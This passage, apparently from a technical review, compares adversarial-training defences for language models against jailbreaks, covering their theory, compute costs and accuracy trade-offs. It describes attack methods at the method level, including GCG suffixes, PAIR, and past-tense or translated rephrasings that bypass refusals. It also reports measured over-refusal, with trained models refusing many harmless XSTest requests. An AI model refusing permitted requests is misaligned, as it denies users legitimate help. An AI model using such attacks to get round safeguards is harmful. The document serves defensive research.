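An embedding ball around a request contains almost no other text, so it is not obvious why training on it should help against suffixes. Fu and Wang give the first theoretical analysis of this question, using a far simpler model that solves linear regression problems from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains N inputs, their outputs under a single hidden rule, and a new input whose output the model must predict. The model has an embedding matrix and one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in real transformers.

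In training, the attack moves the embeddings of all N examples by up to ε each. In testing, it moves the inputs of the last M examples by up to ρ each, before the model embeds them. This stands in for an adversarial suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the error under the test attack is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

plus a constant. Here the σᵢ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, and σ_min is the smallest. Since ε appears only in the denominator, a larger training radius gives a lower limit on the error.

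Suppose, for example, that each input is a single number, the inputs have a variance of 1, there are many examples, and the embedding multiplies each input by w. The trained model then predicts about w²/(w² + ε²) times the correct output, according to Fu and Wang's formula. With w = 1, this factor is 1 when ε = 0 and one half when ε = 1. The smaller factor halves the effect of any change an attacker makes to the examples, but it also makes the prediction without an attack half as large as it should be.

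The bound does not reflect this cost. As ε grows, the bound approaches the constant, which comes from the error of a model that always outputs zero. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be refusing every request. The bound also takes the trained embedding matrix as given. Doubling both ε and every singular value of that matrix leaves the bound unchanged, so a larger radius helps only if training does not enlarge the embeddings in proportion.

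Most importantly, Fu and Wang's model omits the jump from one token to another. Its inputs are continuous, and its trained prediction is linear in the inputs of the examples, so a change ten times as large has exactly ten times the effect. Limiting the effect of small changes therefore also limits the effect of large ones. A real language model has many non-linear layers, and swapping a token moves its embedding far outside the training ball, where the model may behave differently. The regression model also has no harmful or safe answers, since its attacker only tries to make the prediction wrong. In addition, the proof concerns training on an upper bound of the attacked loss rather than the loss itself. The theory makes some transfer from embeddings to text plausible, but it cannot predict how much.

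### ER-CAT

Fu and Wang also used the bound to design a new training method. The fraction in the bound is smallest when the singular values are similar. With ε = 1, singular values of 3 and 1 give (81 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 41, while two singular values of 2 give (16 + 16)/(16 + 1), or about 1.9. Their method, ER-CAT, adds a penalty to CAT's loss equal to β times the sum of squared differences between the singular values of the embedding matrix and their mean. (This β has nothing to do with CAPO's.)

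They compared the two methods on six models and 100 harmful requests, with five answers to each attack prompt. The table gives average attack success rates and win rates against the older OpenAI model.

| Model | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | PAIR, CAT | PAIR, ER-CAT | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 7.8% | 16.0% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 12.2% | 16.2% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
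| Llama 2 7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 13.4% | 4.6% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6% | 16.8% | 15.2% | 13.6% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 18.0% | 16.0% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

On these measures, ER-CAT never improves both robustness and usefulness. Vicuna and Mistral become more useful but somewhat easier to attack, and the reverse is true of the other four models. The tradeoff is still good for Vicuna, whose win rate rises 28 points while attack success rises four to eight points, and for Llama 2, whose win rate falls less than two points while both attacks become much less effective. It is poor for Llama 3.1, whose win rate falls 16 points while attack success falls by only about one.

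It is also unclear how much the new penalty contributes. Fu and Wang gave the safety terms a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT but 0.5 in CAT, and the lower weight alone could make a model more useful. Varying β from 0.2 to 1 produced no clear trend in robustness or win rate. Fu and Wang suggest that their optimizer, which rescales gradients, cancels much of the change. A run with the lower safety weight and no penalty would settle the question, but the published comparison lacks one.

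### Changing the training requests

The methods above vary the attack but rely on a fixed list of harmful requests. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* keeps the list and changes how much each entry counts. Its method, WARDEN, considers all weightings of the attacked examples within a certain distance of the original distribution and trains on the one with the highest loss. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, equal weights give an average of 2, while weights of 30% and 70% give 2.4 and let the harder example influence the update more.

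Hu and colleagues generate new requests instead. They observe that a model can resist an optimized attack and still answer the same request when it is rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language. They argue that these failures come from poor coverage of the prompts people might write, and that a stronger attack around the same few prompts will not fix them. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position. Given the opening of a harmful answer, the model generates prompts that could have led to it.

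For each harmful behavior, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful answers from the model they were about to train. They then ran a modified form of CAT on the resulting 1,600 prompts. They removed the cut-offs and replaced the usual loss on conversations with a penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities. They also set ε to infinity, so the attack has no ball to project back onto and only the number of steps limits it.

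The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3 8B for 100 requests from another benchmark. "Random variation" tries many random changes to the request, and "Generated prompts" uses prompts from a diffusion language model. The last column gives the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded, including repeated direct requests.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random variation | Generated prompts | Any attack |
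|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts, no embedding attack | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

DAT's overall figure of 36% is less than half that of the next best method. The gap is wider on Qwen2.5 14B, where DAT's figure is 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT and 93% for CAT. The fifth row shows that DAT needs both of its parts. Training on generated prompts alone protects well against other generated prompts but leaves the model vulnerable to random variation, and adding the embedding attack to training fixes this.

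Nearly all of DAT's advantage, however, comes from the attack with generated prompts. Unlike the methods it beat, DAT trains on prompts made with the same technique. The test requests were new, so DAT had learned more than a list of topics. Against GCG and PAIR on Llama 3, MixAT did slightly better. The comparison also leaves out past-tense requests and translations, even though failures on these motivated DAT.

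Hu and colleagues support DAT with a theorem. If the loss never exceeds M in absolute value, and the diffusion model's prompts differ from real ones by at most κ on average in total variation (a distance between probability distributions, from 0 to 1), then the average loss on generated prompts is within 2Mκ of the average loss on real ones. But the loss has no bound without cut-offs, and keeping the 16 most effective prompts out of 1,000 deliberately changes their distribution.

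The experiments suggest that this selection is a large part of why DAT works. Training on the 16 most effective prompts for each behavior stopped 78% of attacks with generated prompts, while training on the 16 least effective stopped only 39%. Training on just one effective prompt for each behavior stopped 46%.

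## What the training costs in computation

In adversarial training, the attack usually takes more computation than the weight update that follows it. The difference depends on the number of attack steps, the share of the data attacked and the kind of attack.

### Counting the passes

A forward pass runs an input through the network to compute the loss, and a backward pass works back through it to compute a gradient. One step of ordinary training needs one of each. A PGD attack with K steps adds K more pairs to each training step, for a total of K + 1. With seven attack steps, the setting Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, training takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. With ten, it takes 11 times as much.

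This count assumes that every pair takes the same amount of computation, which is only roughly true. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard estimate for a language model with N weights reading D tokens. A forward pass takes about 2ND arithmetic operations. A backward pass takes another 2ND if it finds only the gradient for the input, as in an attack, and 4ND if it also finds the gradient for every weight.

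| What the training changes | Ordinary step | Step with K attack steps | Ratio, K = 7 | Ratio, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 6ND | (4K + 6)ND | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| Small adapters only | about 4ND | about (4K + 4)ND | 8 | 11 |

The K + 1 rule is therefore accurate for adapters but overestimates the computation needed for full training. With ten attack steps, adapter training takes 44ND in total, slightly less than the 46ND for full training. The saving is small because the attack has to go through the whole model even when its weights are frozen.

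### Attacking only the safety data

Adversarial training of language models rarely attacks every example. If only a share f of the batch is attacked, the ratio of its computation to that of ordinary training falls from 1 + K to about 1 + fK, where K is the number of attack steps. CAT, the embedding-attack method of Xhonneux and colleagues, attacks eight of the 64 examples in a batch. In the update, each of those eight needs two pairs of forward and backward passes, one for the safe answer and one for the harmful answer. A batch would take 56 + 16 = 72 pairs without the attack, and ten attack steps on eight examples add 80. The attack therefore roughly doubles the computation in a training step instead of multiplying it by 11.

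Measured training times suggest an even smaller increase. In *MIXAT*, Dékány and colleagues compared training four models on paraphrased requests alone with training them with embedding attacks added, using the same number of updates on the same GPUs. Adding the attacks increased the time for Zephyr 7B from 2 hours 50 minutes to 4 hours, or 41%, and the time for the other three models by 20% to 75%. Harmful requests are probably shorter than ordinary conversations, so the extra passes take less computation than the average pass.

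### What happens to memory

Attack steps run one after another, so the program can discard the intermediate values from each step before starting the next, keeping only the alteration. For a prompt of 256 tokens with embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the alteration is about a million numbers, or two megabytes at 16 bits each, compared with 14 gigabytes for the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model. In the same four comparisons, adding embedding attacks raised memory use by less than 10% on three models and lowered it slightly on the fourth.

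Adapters reduce memory use more than computing time. The usual optimizer, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. At 32 bits each, these averages take 56 gigabytes for seven billion weights, but only 0.56 gigabytes for adapters with 1% as many weights. Xhonneux and colleagues also compressed the frozen weights to four bits each, which shrinks them from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5.

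### Searching for suffixes against moving embeddings

The large reductions in computation for language models came from replacing a search over tokens with PGD on embeddings. R2D2 improves its suffixes with five steps of GCG at a time. Each step uses 512 forward passes to test candidate token swaps, plus one forward and one backward pass to compute the gradient, for a total of 2,565 forward and five backward passes per example. CAT and its variant CAPO use ten forward and ten backward passes per example, so R2D2 uses 128.5 times as many passes overall (2,570 compared with 20).

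Xhonneux and colleagues also report that their training needs at least 299 times less computation overall than R2D2, and they give the underlying numbers in their appendix.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per attacked example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Attacked examples per batch | 32 of 256 | 8 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| Weight updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Passes in the whole training run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |

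The figure of 299 compares R2D2 with CAPO, which attacks every example. Against CAT the ratio is about 708. (The formula for CAT's total uses 54 ordinary conversations per batch where the batch size implies 56, but correcting this changes the total by only 1%.)

R2D2's total is less certain because *HarmBench* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes a run of 500 updates instead of 2,000, with eight suffixes improved at each update instead of 32. If eight is the total across all GPUs rather than the number per GPU, the same formula gives about 10.6 million passes, 19 times CAPO's total and 45 times CAT's.

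### GPU-hours

Pass counts leave out memory traffic, padding and other things that slow a real program, so recorded running times are a useful check. The table gives the estimates in *MIXAT* for Zephyr 7B, with the R2D2 time taken from *HarmBench*. An H200 is a newer and faster GPU than an A100, so hours on the two are not comparable.

| Training | GPUs | Updates | GPU-hours | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
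| R2D2 | 8 A100 | 500 or 2,000 | 128 | $192 |
| CAT | 2 A100 | 760 | 13.3 | $20 |
| MixAT | 2 A100 | 300 | 8 | $11 |
| MixAT | 1 H200 | 300 | 2.1 | $11 |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 1 H200 | 300 | 16 | $80 |
| Latent adversarial training | 1 H200 | 100 | 1.7 | $8 |

By this measure, R2D2 takes about ten times as much computation as CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues measured a much larger gap on a single A100, where an update took 1,568 seconds for R2D2 and 3.2 seconds for CAT, a ratio of about 490. But at those speeds, 2,000 updates of R2D2 would take 871 GPU-hours, nearly seven times what *HarmBench* recorded, while 780 updates of CAT would take only 42 minutes. The two teams evidently ran the methods under very different conditions. The ratio of ten is the better guide to the computation someone would need because it comes from complete training runs, though different teams did those runs too.

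MixAT takes less computation than CAT only because it trains for fewer updates. Each update takes 48 seconds, compared with 32 for CAT. When Dékány and colleagues trained CAT on MixAT's shorter schedule, at least one attack succeeded on 75% of requests, compared with 67.5% for their full-length CAT run. The difference is only three requests out of 40, so much of CAT's longer training may be unnecessary.

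The extended version of MixAT uses only a few GCG suffixes, each from a search of just 100 steps, but training takes about eight times as long as it would without them. The paper's text gives the increase as eight times in one place and five in another, but its table lists between 7.7 and 8.1 times for all three models tested.

Testing can take more computation than adversarial training. A GCG attack of 500 steps, the length Dékány and colleagues used in their tests, takes about 257,000 passes for a single request if it tries 512 candidates per step, while CAT's whole training run takes 234,000. This helps explain why both teams tested most of their models on only 40 requests.

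### Reusing gradients and taking fewer steps

Image researchers looked for ways to avoid the K + 1 passes per weight update well before anyone trained a large language model this way. In 2019, Ali Shafahi and colleagues proposed free adversarial training, which gets two gradients from one backward pass. It uses one to update the weights and the other to update the alteration, then repeats the same batch several times so that the alteration can grow. With eight repeats and an eighth as many epochs, the total computation is close to that of ordinary training. The drawbacks are that each attack step uses a gradient computed before the latest weight update, and that the network sees the same images many times in a row.

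FreeLB, which Chen Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2020 for language models such as BERT, keeps the weights fixed during the attack, collects their gradient at every step, and then updates them once with the average. It needs K pairs of passes instead of PGD's K + 1, but every pair includes the gradient for the weights. By the estimate above, full training takes 6K with FreeLB and 4K + 6 with PGD, so FreeLB saves operations only when K is below three. FreeLB also trains partly on the weaker alterations from early in the attack.

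A simpler way to reduce computation is to take a single attack step. For CAPO, this reduces the passes per update from 1,536 to 384. For CAT, which attacks only an eighth of each batch, it would reduce them from 304 to 160. On Gemma, Xhonneux and colleagues found that one-step CAPO lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 2.5 points, compared with 1.4 for ten steps. One-step training also risks the sudden collapse seen when it is used on images.

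If the attack has to be a token search, training on shorter suffixes may reduce the computation. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* cites a 2025 finding by Fu and colleagues that training on suffixes of a given length protects against quadratically longer ones. A defender would then need only to double the training length to cover suffixes four times as long.

### Attacking a smaller copy of the model

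He et al. build on latent adversarial training, where they estimate that eight PGD steps take about two thirds of the computation. Their method reduces the computation in two ways. It freezes the model and trains only a small correction to the hidden states at one layer, with at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model. It also runs the attack on a pruned copy of the model, then applies the resulting perturbation to the full model for the update.

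The pruning method removes neurons from the feed-forward blocks, which hold about two thirds of a transformer's weights. It multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, adds up the absolute values of these products over a small sample of texts, and removes the quarter of neurons with the lowest totals.

The method was tested on classifiers built from language models. For film reviews, the table shows the computation per training example, in trillions of operations, and the success rate of the GCG attack. Without any defense, GCG succeeded at least 97% of the time.

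| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, operations | GCG | Qwen2.5 3B, operations | GCG | Pythia 1.4B, operations | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 3,750 | 58% | 331 | 35% | 162 | 19% |
| CAT | 185 | 8% | 76 | 35% | 32 | 19% |
| Latent adversarial training | 167 | 2% | 66 | 10% | 29 | 14% |
| He and colleagues | 140 | 15% | 39 | 26% | 20 | 33% |

Compared with latent adversarial training, the method uses 30% fewer operations on average, but GCG's success rate is 13 to 19 percentage points higher. GCG was also a weak attack in these tests because it ran for only ten rounds. The paper's formulas give the Llama figure of 140 only if the attack runs on the full model. Pruning a quarter of the feed-forward neurons should reduce it to about 121. Either that run did not use the pruned copy, or the estimate leaves out the savings from pruning.

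Measured time per step fell by 32% on Pythia but only 13% on Qwen, because some of that time is fixed overhead that does not shrink with the number of operations. Peak memory fell by 57% on Pythia and 74% on Qwen.

The method's computation also can't be cut much further without weakening the defense. Pruning half of the neurons in the Pythia copy instead of a quarter raised GCG's success rate from 33% to 89%, and pruning a random quarter raised it to 95%, almost as high as with no defense. Alterations found on a badly pruned copy evidently have little effect on the full model, so it learns little from them. Shrinking the correction was just as harmful. On Llama, lowering its rank from 64 to 16 raised GCG's success rate from 15% to 87%.

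Attacks on vectors take little computation, but training on them can fail where training on token search works. In a task where a classifier checks whether two passwords match, the inputs have only 12 to 20 tokens, so a ten-token suffix is a large change. GCG succeeded 88% of the time after latent adversarial training and 52% after He and colleagues' method, but only 4% after R2D2, which trains on token search.

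### How cost and benefit change with model size

For a fixed number of updates, the computation needed for training rises roughly in proportion to the size of the model. Dékány and colleagues needed 11 H200-hours to train a 14-billion-parameter model with CAT and 23 to train a 32-billion-parameter model. With MixAT, they needed 6 H200-hours for the smaller model and 10.5 for the larger one, and training the larger one cost about $53.

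A larger model needs more computation per update, but it might need fewer updates, which could offset the difference. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this on classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. In each round of training, they attacked 200 new examples with GCG, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

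Larger models needed fewer training rounds to become equally robust, but not few enough to save computation. A model ten times as large would have to reach the same robustness in a tenth of the rounds to use no more computation. After training on suffix attacks, larger models were better than smaller ones at resisting attack tokens inserted 90% of the way through the text, but no model reliably resisted attack tokens at the beginning.

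For a spam-filtering task, Howe and colleagues adversarially trained Pythia models using 0.001% of each model's original training compute. An attack that used a tenth as much compute on one message succeeded half the time before this training and less than 10% of the time afterwards.

Attackers can also use more compute. For every model size that Howe and colleagues studied, when the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker needed more compute, but less than twice as much, to keep the success rate at 2%. However, the defender trains the model only once, while the attacker has to run this attack again for every message.

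Larger models also favored the defender, because attacking them took more compute for a given amount of compute used in defense. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking large enough models will eventually take more compute than defending them. They are extrapolating from classifiers trained with GCG, and they note that training with latent attacks, which need less compute, might favor the defender further.

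A model that takes more compute to attack is not necessarily more robust. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured the compute needed to jailbreak Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Attacking the larger models took more compute, partly because each query to them takes more, but they were not correspondingly harder to jailbreak, and the benefit of size varied with the attack.

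## What the training costs in accuracy and helpfulness

Adversarial training usually makes a model worse at ordinary tasks. An image classifier becomes less accurate on unaltered images, and its accuracy falls further as the perturbation radius grows. A chatbot keeps most of its knowledge but starts refusing harmless requests, a problem the usual tests can miss. Researchers disagree about whether this decline in performance is unavoidable or comes from too little data and imperfect training.

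### A task where robustness has to cost accuracy

In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust, however much data it trains on. Each input belongs to class +1 or class −1 and has two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals the class label with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise.
- Many weak features each follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small.

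Suppose p is 0.95, η is 0.03 and there are 10,000 weak features. A single weak feature carries almost no information about the class. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 or −0.03, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the class 99.9% of the time. The strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy, so ordinary training favors the weak ones.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 2η, or 0.06, can subtract 0.06 from every weak feature of a class +1 input, which gives those features the same distribution as in class −1. A classifier that relies on their average is then right only 0.1% of the time. A change of 0.06 is far too small to reverse the strong feature.

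Tsipras and colleagues proved that, against this attacker, a classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 19, or 19%.

The 19 comes from counting outcomes for 1,000 attacked inputs of class +1 and 1,000 unaltered inputs of class −1. Their weak features look alike. The strong feature is +1 in about 950 of the attacked inputs and 50 of the unaltered ones, and the classifier cannot distinguish these 950 from these 50. If it misclassifies 1% of clean inputs in each class, it can label only ten of the 50, or one in five, as +1. It then also labels one in five of the 950 as +1, which is 190 of the 1,000 attacked inputs. Making the ten errors on inputs with a strong feature of −1 instead would gain almost nothing, because few attacked inputs have that value.

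Here, a classifier that ignores the weak features still gets 95% of inputs right with or without the attack, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by about five points.

### Two kinds of robust error

Hongyang Zhang and colleagues based TRADES, their 2019 training method, on a simple identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right unaltered but would get wrong after some allowed alteration. In the earlier example with 100 images, the natural error was 10%. The boundary error was at least 30%, because PGD fooled the network on 30 images that it had classified correctly.

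Reducing natural error can increase boundary error, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example in which the inputs lie on a line and the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that learns every stripe has no natural error, but its boundary error is 100% because an attacker can always move an input into a neighboring stripe. A classifier that ignores the input and always gives the same label has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error, the sum of the two, is half as large.

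TRADES gives each kind of error its own term in the loss:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ).

Here f(x) stands for the network's output probabilities, and KL measures how much they change under the alteration. The first term depends only on clean inputs. The second, weighted by β, penalizes that change whether or not the outputs are correct. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 49.1% to 56.6%.

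### Well-separated classes and more data

Both artificial tasks put the two classes within the attacker's reach, but photographs of different things are usually much further apart. In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured the distance between images from different classes in several standard datasets. The closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set was about 0.21 (54/255) apart in the ℓ∞ norm. This is nearly seven times the usual radius of 8/255, so the balls around the two images are far from touching. Yang and colleagues proved that when classes are this well separated, some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

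On this view, the trade-off comes from the training methods. Yang and colleagues found that existing methods either failed to make networks smooth enough around the data or generalized poorly to new images. But the proof shows only that a suitable classifier exists, not how to find it from a limited number of examples.

A large part of the difficulty is the amount of data that robustness requires. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that for two bell-curve classes in d dimensions, one example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows roughly as √d. For an image with 3,072 values, √d is about 55.

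Results on the RobustBench ranking fit this account. At a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the original PGD-trained network had about 87% clean accuracy and 44% accuracy under AutoAttack. A 2023 network trained with 50 million artificial images reached 93.3% and 70.7%. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 93.7% and 73.7%. Both accuracies rose, so robustness can improve without lowering clean accuracy.

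Adversarially trained classifiers are still less accurate than the best ordinary ones, which exceed 99% on the same photographs. Part of the robustness gap may also be permanent at this radius. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated from a small test that human accuracy on attacked images levels off near 90%, because some of these images no longer show the labeled object. This problem can't be detected from the distances between dataset images, since an attack can make a frog unrecognizable without turning the picture into any other in the dataset.

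Certified training lowers clean accuracy far more than PGD training does at this radius, so the RobustBench figures are a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost by training for provable robustness.

### Embedding attacks that raised accuracy

Language researchers first used attacks on embeddings to improve accuracy on unaltered text. In 2020, FreeLB raised the average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4 for a BERT model and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large, a stronger model. SMART and ALUM, two other methods from that year, penalize changes in a model's output when its embeddings are slightly perturbed. SMART applies this penalty during fine-tuning, and ALUM can also apply it during pretraining. Both methods improved accuracy on unaltered text.

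In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared embedding attacks with word substitution. They fine-tuned BERT on film reviews from either IMDB or the much shorter MR, and also tested it on Yelp business reviews. The last two columns give the average success rate of four word-substitution attacks.

| Training | IMDB | IMDB to Yelp | MR | MR to Yelp | Attacks, IMDB | Attacks, MR |
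|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 91.2% | 85.3% | 87.1% | 63.8% | 62.0% |
| PGD on embeddings | 93.8% | 92.1% | 86.6% | 88.2% | 66.2% | 60.5% |
| Word substitution, A2T | 92.6% | 90.0% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 59.5% | 56.1% |
| Word substitution, BERT-Attack | 92.6% | 90.0% | 84.6% | 80.4% | 52.6% | 56.1% |

PGD on embeddings raised accuracy in all four tests, while training on substituted words lowered it in all four. The order is reversed for robustness, where the embedding attack barely helped on MR and made the IMDB model slightly easier to fool. The accuracy gain therefore came with almost no robustness to word swaps. (Altinisik and colleagues believed they were the first to report such a gain in language models, but FreeLB's results are older.)

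One explanation for the loss is that word substitution can change what a text means. If an attack turns "a gripping film" into "a grasping film", training still labels the review positive, and the model learns from a wrong or doubtful example. Perturbations within an embedding ball that contains no other text are safe for accuracy because they cannot turn the review into one with a different meaning. The absence of other text also makes the ball a poor model of an attacker.

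The size of the perturbation matters too. Altinisik and colleagues limited it to an ℓ2 length of 0.003, a tiny fraction of a typical embedding's length. They also analyze a regression with one weight θ, in which the loss adds a penalty for the change in output when the input moves by δ. For a single example, the best weight is

θ = xy / (x² + δ²).

With x = y = 1, a δ of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.99, while a δ of 1 gives 0.5. The smaller perturbation shrinks the weight slightly, which can reduce overfitting to noisy data. The larger one makes the model predict 0.5 when the correct value is 1.

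Overfitting is a serious risk when a large pretrained model trains on a small set of labelled texts, so mild shrinkage helps. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar effect with images. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they trained on only a small number of digit images, but with more training images the robust networks had lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. Training on the much larger datasets on RobustBench recovered some of the lost accuracy.

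Altinisik and colleagues propose as a further reason that embedding attacks make neurons more specialized. They fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech and looked at the words that most activated the top neurons for eight tags. After PGD training, 66% of those words carried the expected tag, compared with 46% after ordinary training, but the number for past-tense verbs fell from five out of five to none. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because a classifier that used only the ten top-ranked neurons improved only from 34.2% to 35.3%.

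Safety training for chatbots meets few of these favorable conditions. It uses larger perturbations and applies them to harmful requests, to teach the model to refuse rather than to do useful tasks better. It does not perturb the conversations meant to keep the model useful.

### Knowledge scores and refusals

The comparison in *MIXAT* shows that adversarial training reduces chatbots' accuracy and helpfulness unevenly. Dékány and colleagues tried each of 40 harmful requests in seven ways, ranging from the bare request to optimized suffixes and rewritten prompts. In the last column below, a model fails on a request if at least one attempt worked. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test in 57 subjects. MT-Bench uses a judge model to score open-ended answers, and its scores are shown here out of 100. XSTest contains 250 harmless requests that look dangerous, such as asking how to kill a Python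 process, and compliance is the share that the model answers.

| Model and training | MMLU | MT-Bench | XSTest compliance | At least one attack works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, undefended | 56.2% | 61.4 | 98.8% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 56.1% | 50.2 | 33.6% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 54.8% | 55.5 | 50.8% | 70.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, MixAT | 55.8% | 54.3 | 74.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, undefended | 60.8% | 73.3 | 98.0% | 90.0% |
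| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 58.0% | 65.7 | 48.4% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial training | 58.3% | 67.3 | 63.6% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 59.1% | 55.6 | 40.0% | 25.0% |

MMLU falls by at most three points, but XSTest compliance falls by at least 24, so MMLU alone understates the loss. For MixAT on Llama 3, compliance falls from 98% to 40%, which means the model refuses 150 of the 250 harmless requests instead of five.

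The two right-hand columns should be read together, because a model that refuses everything resists every attack. On Zephyr, MixAT is better than R2D2 and CAT in both columns. On Llama 3, MixAT leaves fewer requests open to attack than latent adversarial training, but it refuses more harmless requests and gives worse open-ended answers.

Compliance also varies greatly between runs. Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr with MixAT three times, changing only the random seed, and XSTest compliance was 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8%. The share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded was 12.5% each time. (The 15% in the table comes from one round of attacks on one of these models, and other rounds gave 12.5% and 17.5%.) A difference of ten or even twenty points in compliance between two methods can therefore be due to the random seed. The 58-point fall on Llama 3 is too large to be explained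 by the seed.

The kind of harmful request in the training data may also matter. When MixAT attacked only paraphrased requests, Zephyr's compliance was 93.6% and at least one attack worked on 12.5% of requests. When it attacked only the original short requests, compliance was 45.6% and at least one attack worked on 75%. The paraphrases are longer and more conversational, so the model may not learn to treat short, blunt questions as a sign of harm. But the results between these two extremes show no clear trend, and each comes from a single run.

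Coalson and Hong (2026) tested CAT and latent adversarial training on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. The averages follow the same pattern.

| Average over five models | Undefended | CAT | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, six attacks | 28.4% | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy on six general tests | 63.4% | 62.7% | 62.1% |
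| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Ordinary instructions answered | 98.4% | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| XSTest requests answered | 92.4% | 46.4% | 61.2% |

The ordinary instructions come from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday tasks. The models still answer about 94% of these, so the extra refusals are mainly of requests that resemble harmful ones. Coalson and Hong summarize each method by averaging the last two rows, which gives latent adversarial training 77.6%, but that average describes neither kind of request well. Their XSTest figures come from only 50 requests per model and can differ a lot from those in *MIXAT*. For CAT on Llama 3, for example, Coalson and Hong found a compliance rate of 18%.

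### Tests that miss the damage

A chat template is the set of markers that a program puts around a user's message to show whose turn it is. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that researchers had been testing robustness with the template and usefulness without it. A model can then refuse nearly everything when the template is present and still get a high knowledge score, because the knowledge test omits the template. A deployed chatbot uses the template for every prompt, whatever its content, so it could not combine the two results.

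Testing R2D2 without the template can hide much of its loss in accuracy. In *MIXAT*, R2D2 scores 56.1% on MMLU without the template, within 0.1 points of the undefended model. With the template, it scores 47.8%, which is 7.8 points below the undefended model's 55.6%. R2D2 also drops from 52.9% to 42.1% on the harder of two sets of school science questions.

Some models show no hidden loss when tested with the template. CAT on Zephyr scores 55.2% on MMLU with it, close to the undefended model. On Llama 3, CAT and MixAT both score higher than the undefended model when all three use the template.

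Xhonneux and colleagues also counted outright refusals on 5,700 MMLU questions asked with the template. The undefended models refused none, while R2D2 refused 308. Among the models trained with CAT, Zephyr refused 217, but Phi-3-Mini refused only 20 and Gemma five. If R2D2 would have answered slightly more than half of its 308 questions correctly, the refusals lowered its score by about three points. They probably do not explain the whole drop that *MIXAT* reports for R2D2, although the two teams ran the test differently.

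Some tests cannot detect refusals even with the template. Scoring for the science questions above, for instance, compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers. A model that would have replied "Sorry, I can't do that" still gets credit if it assigns the highest probability to the correct answer.

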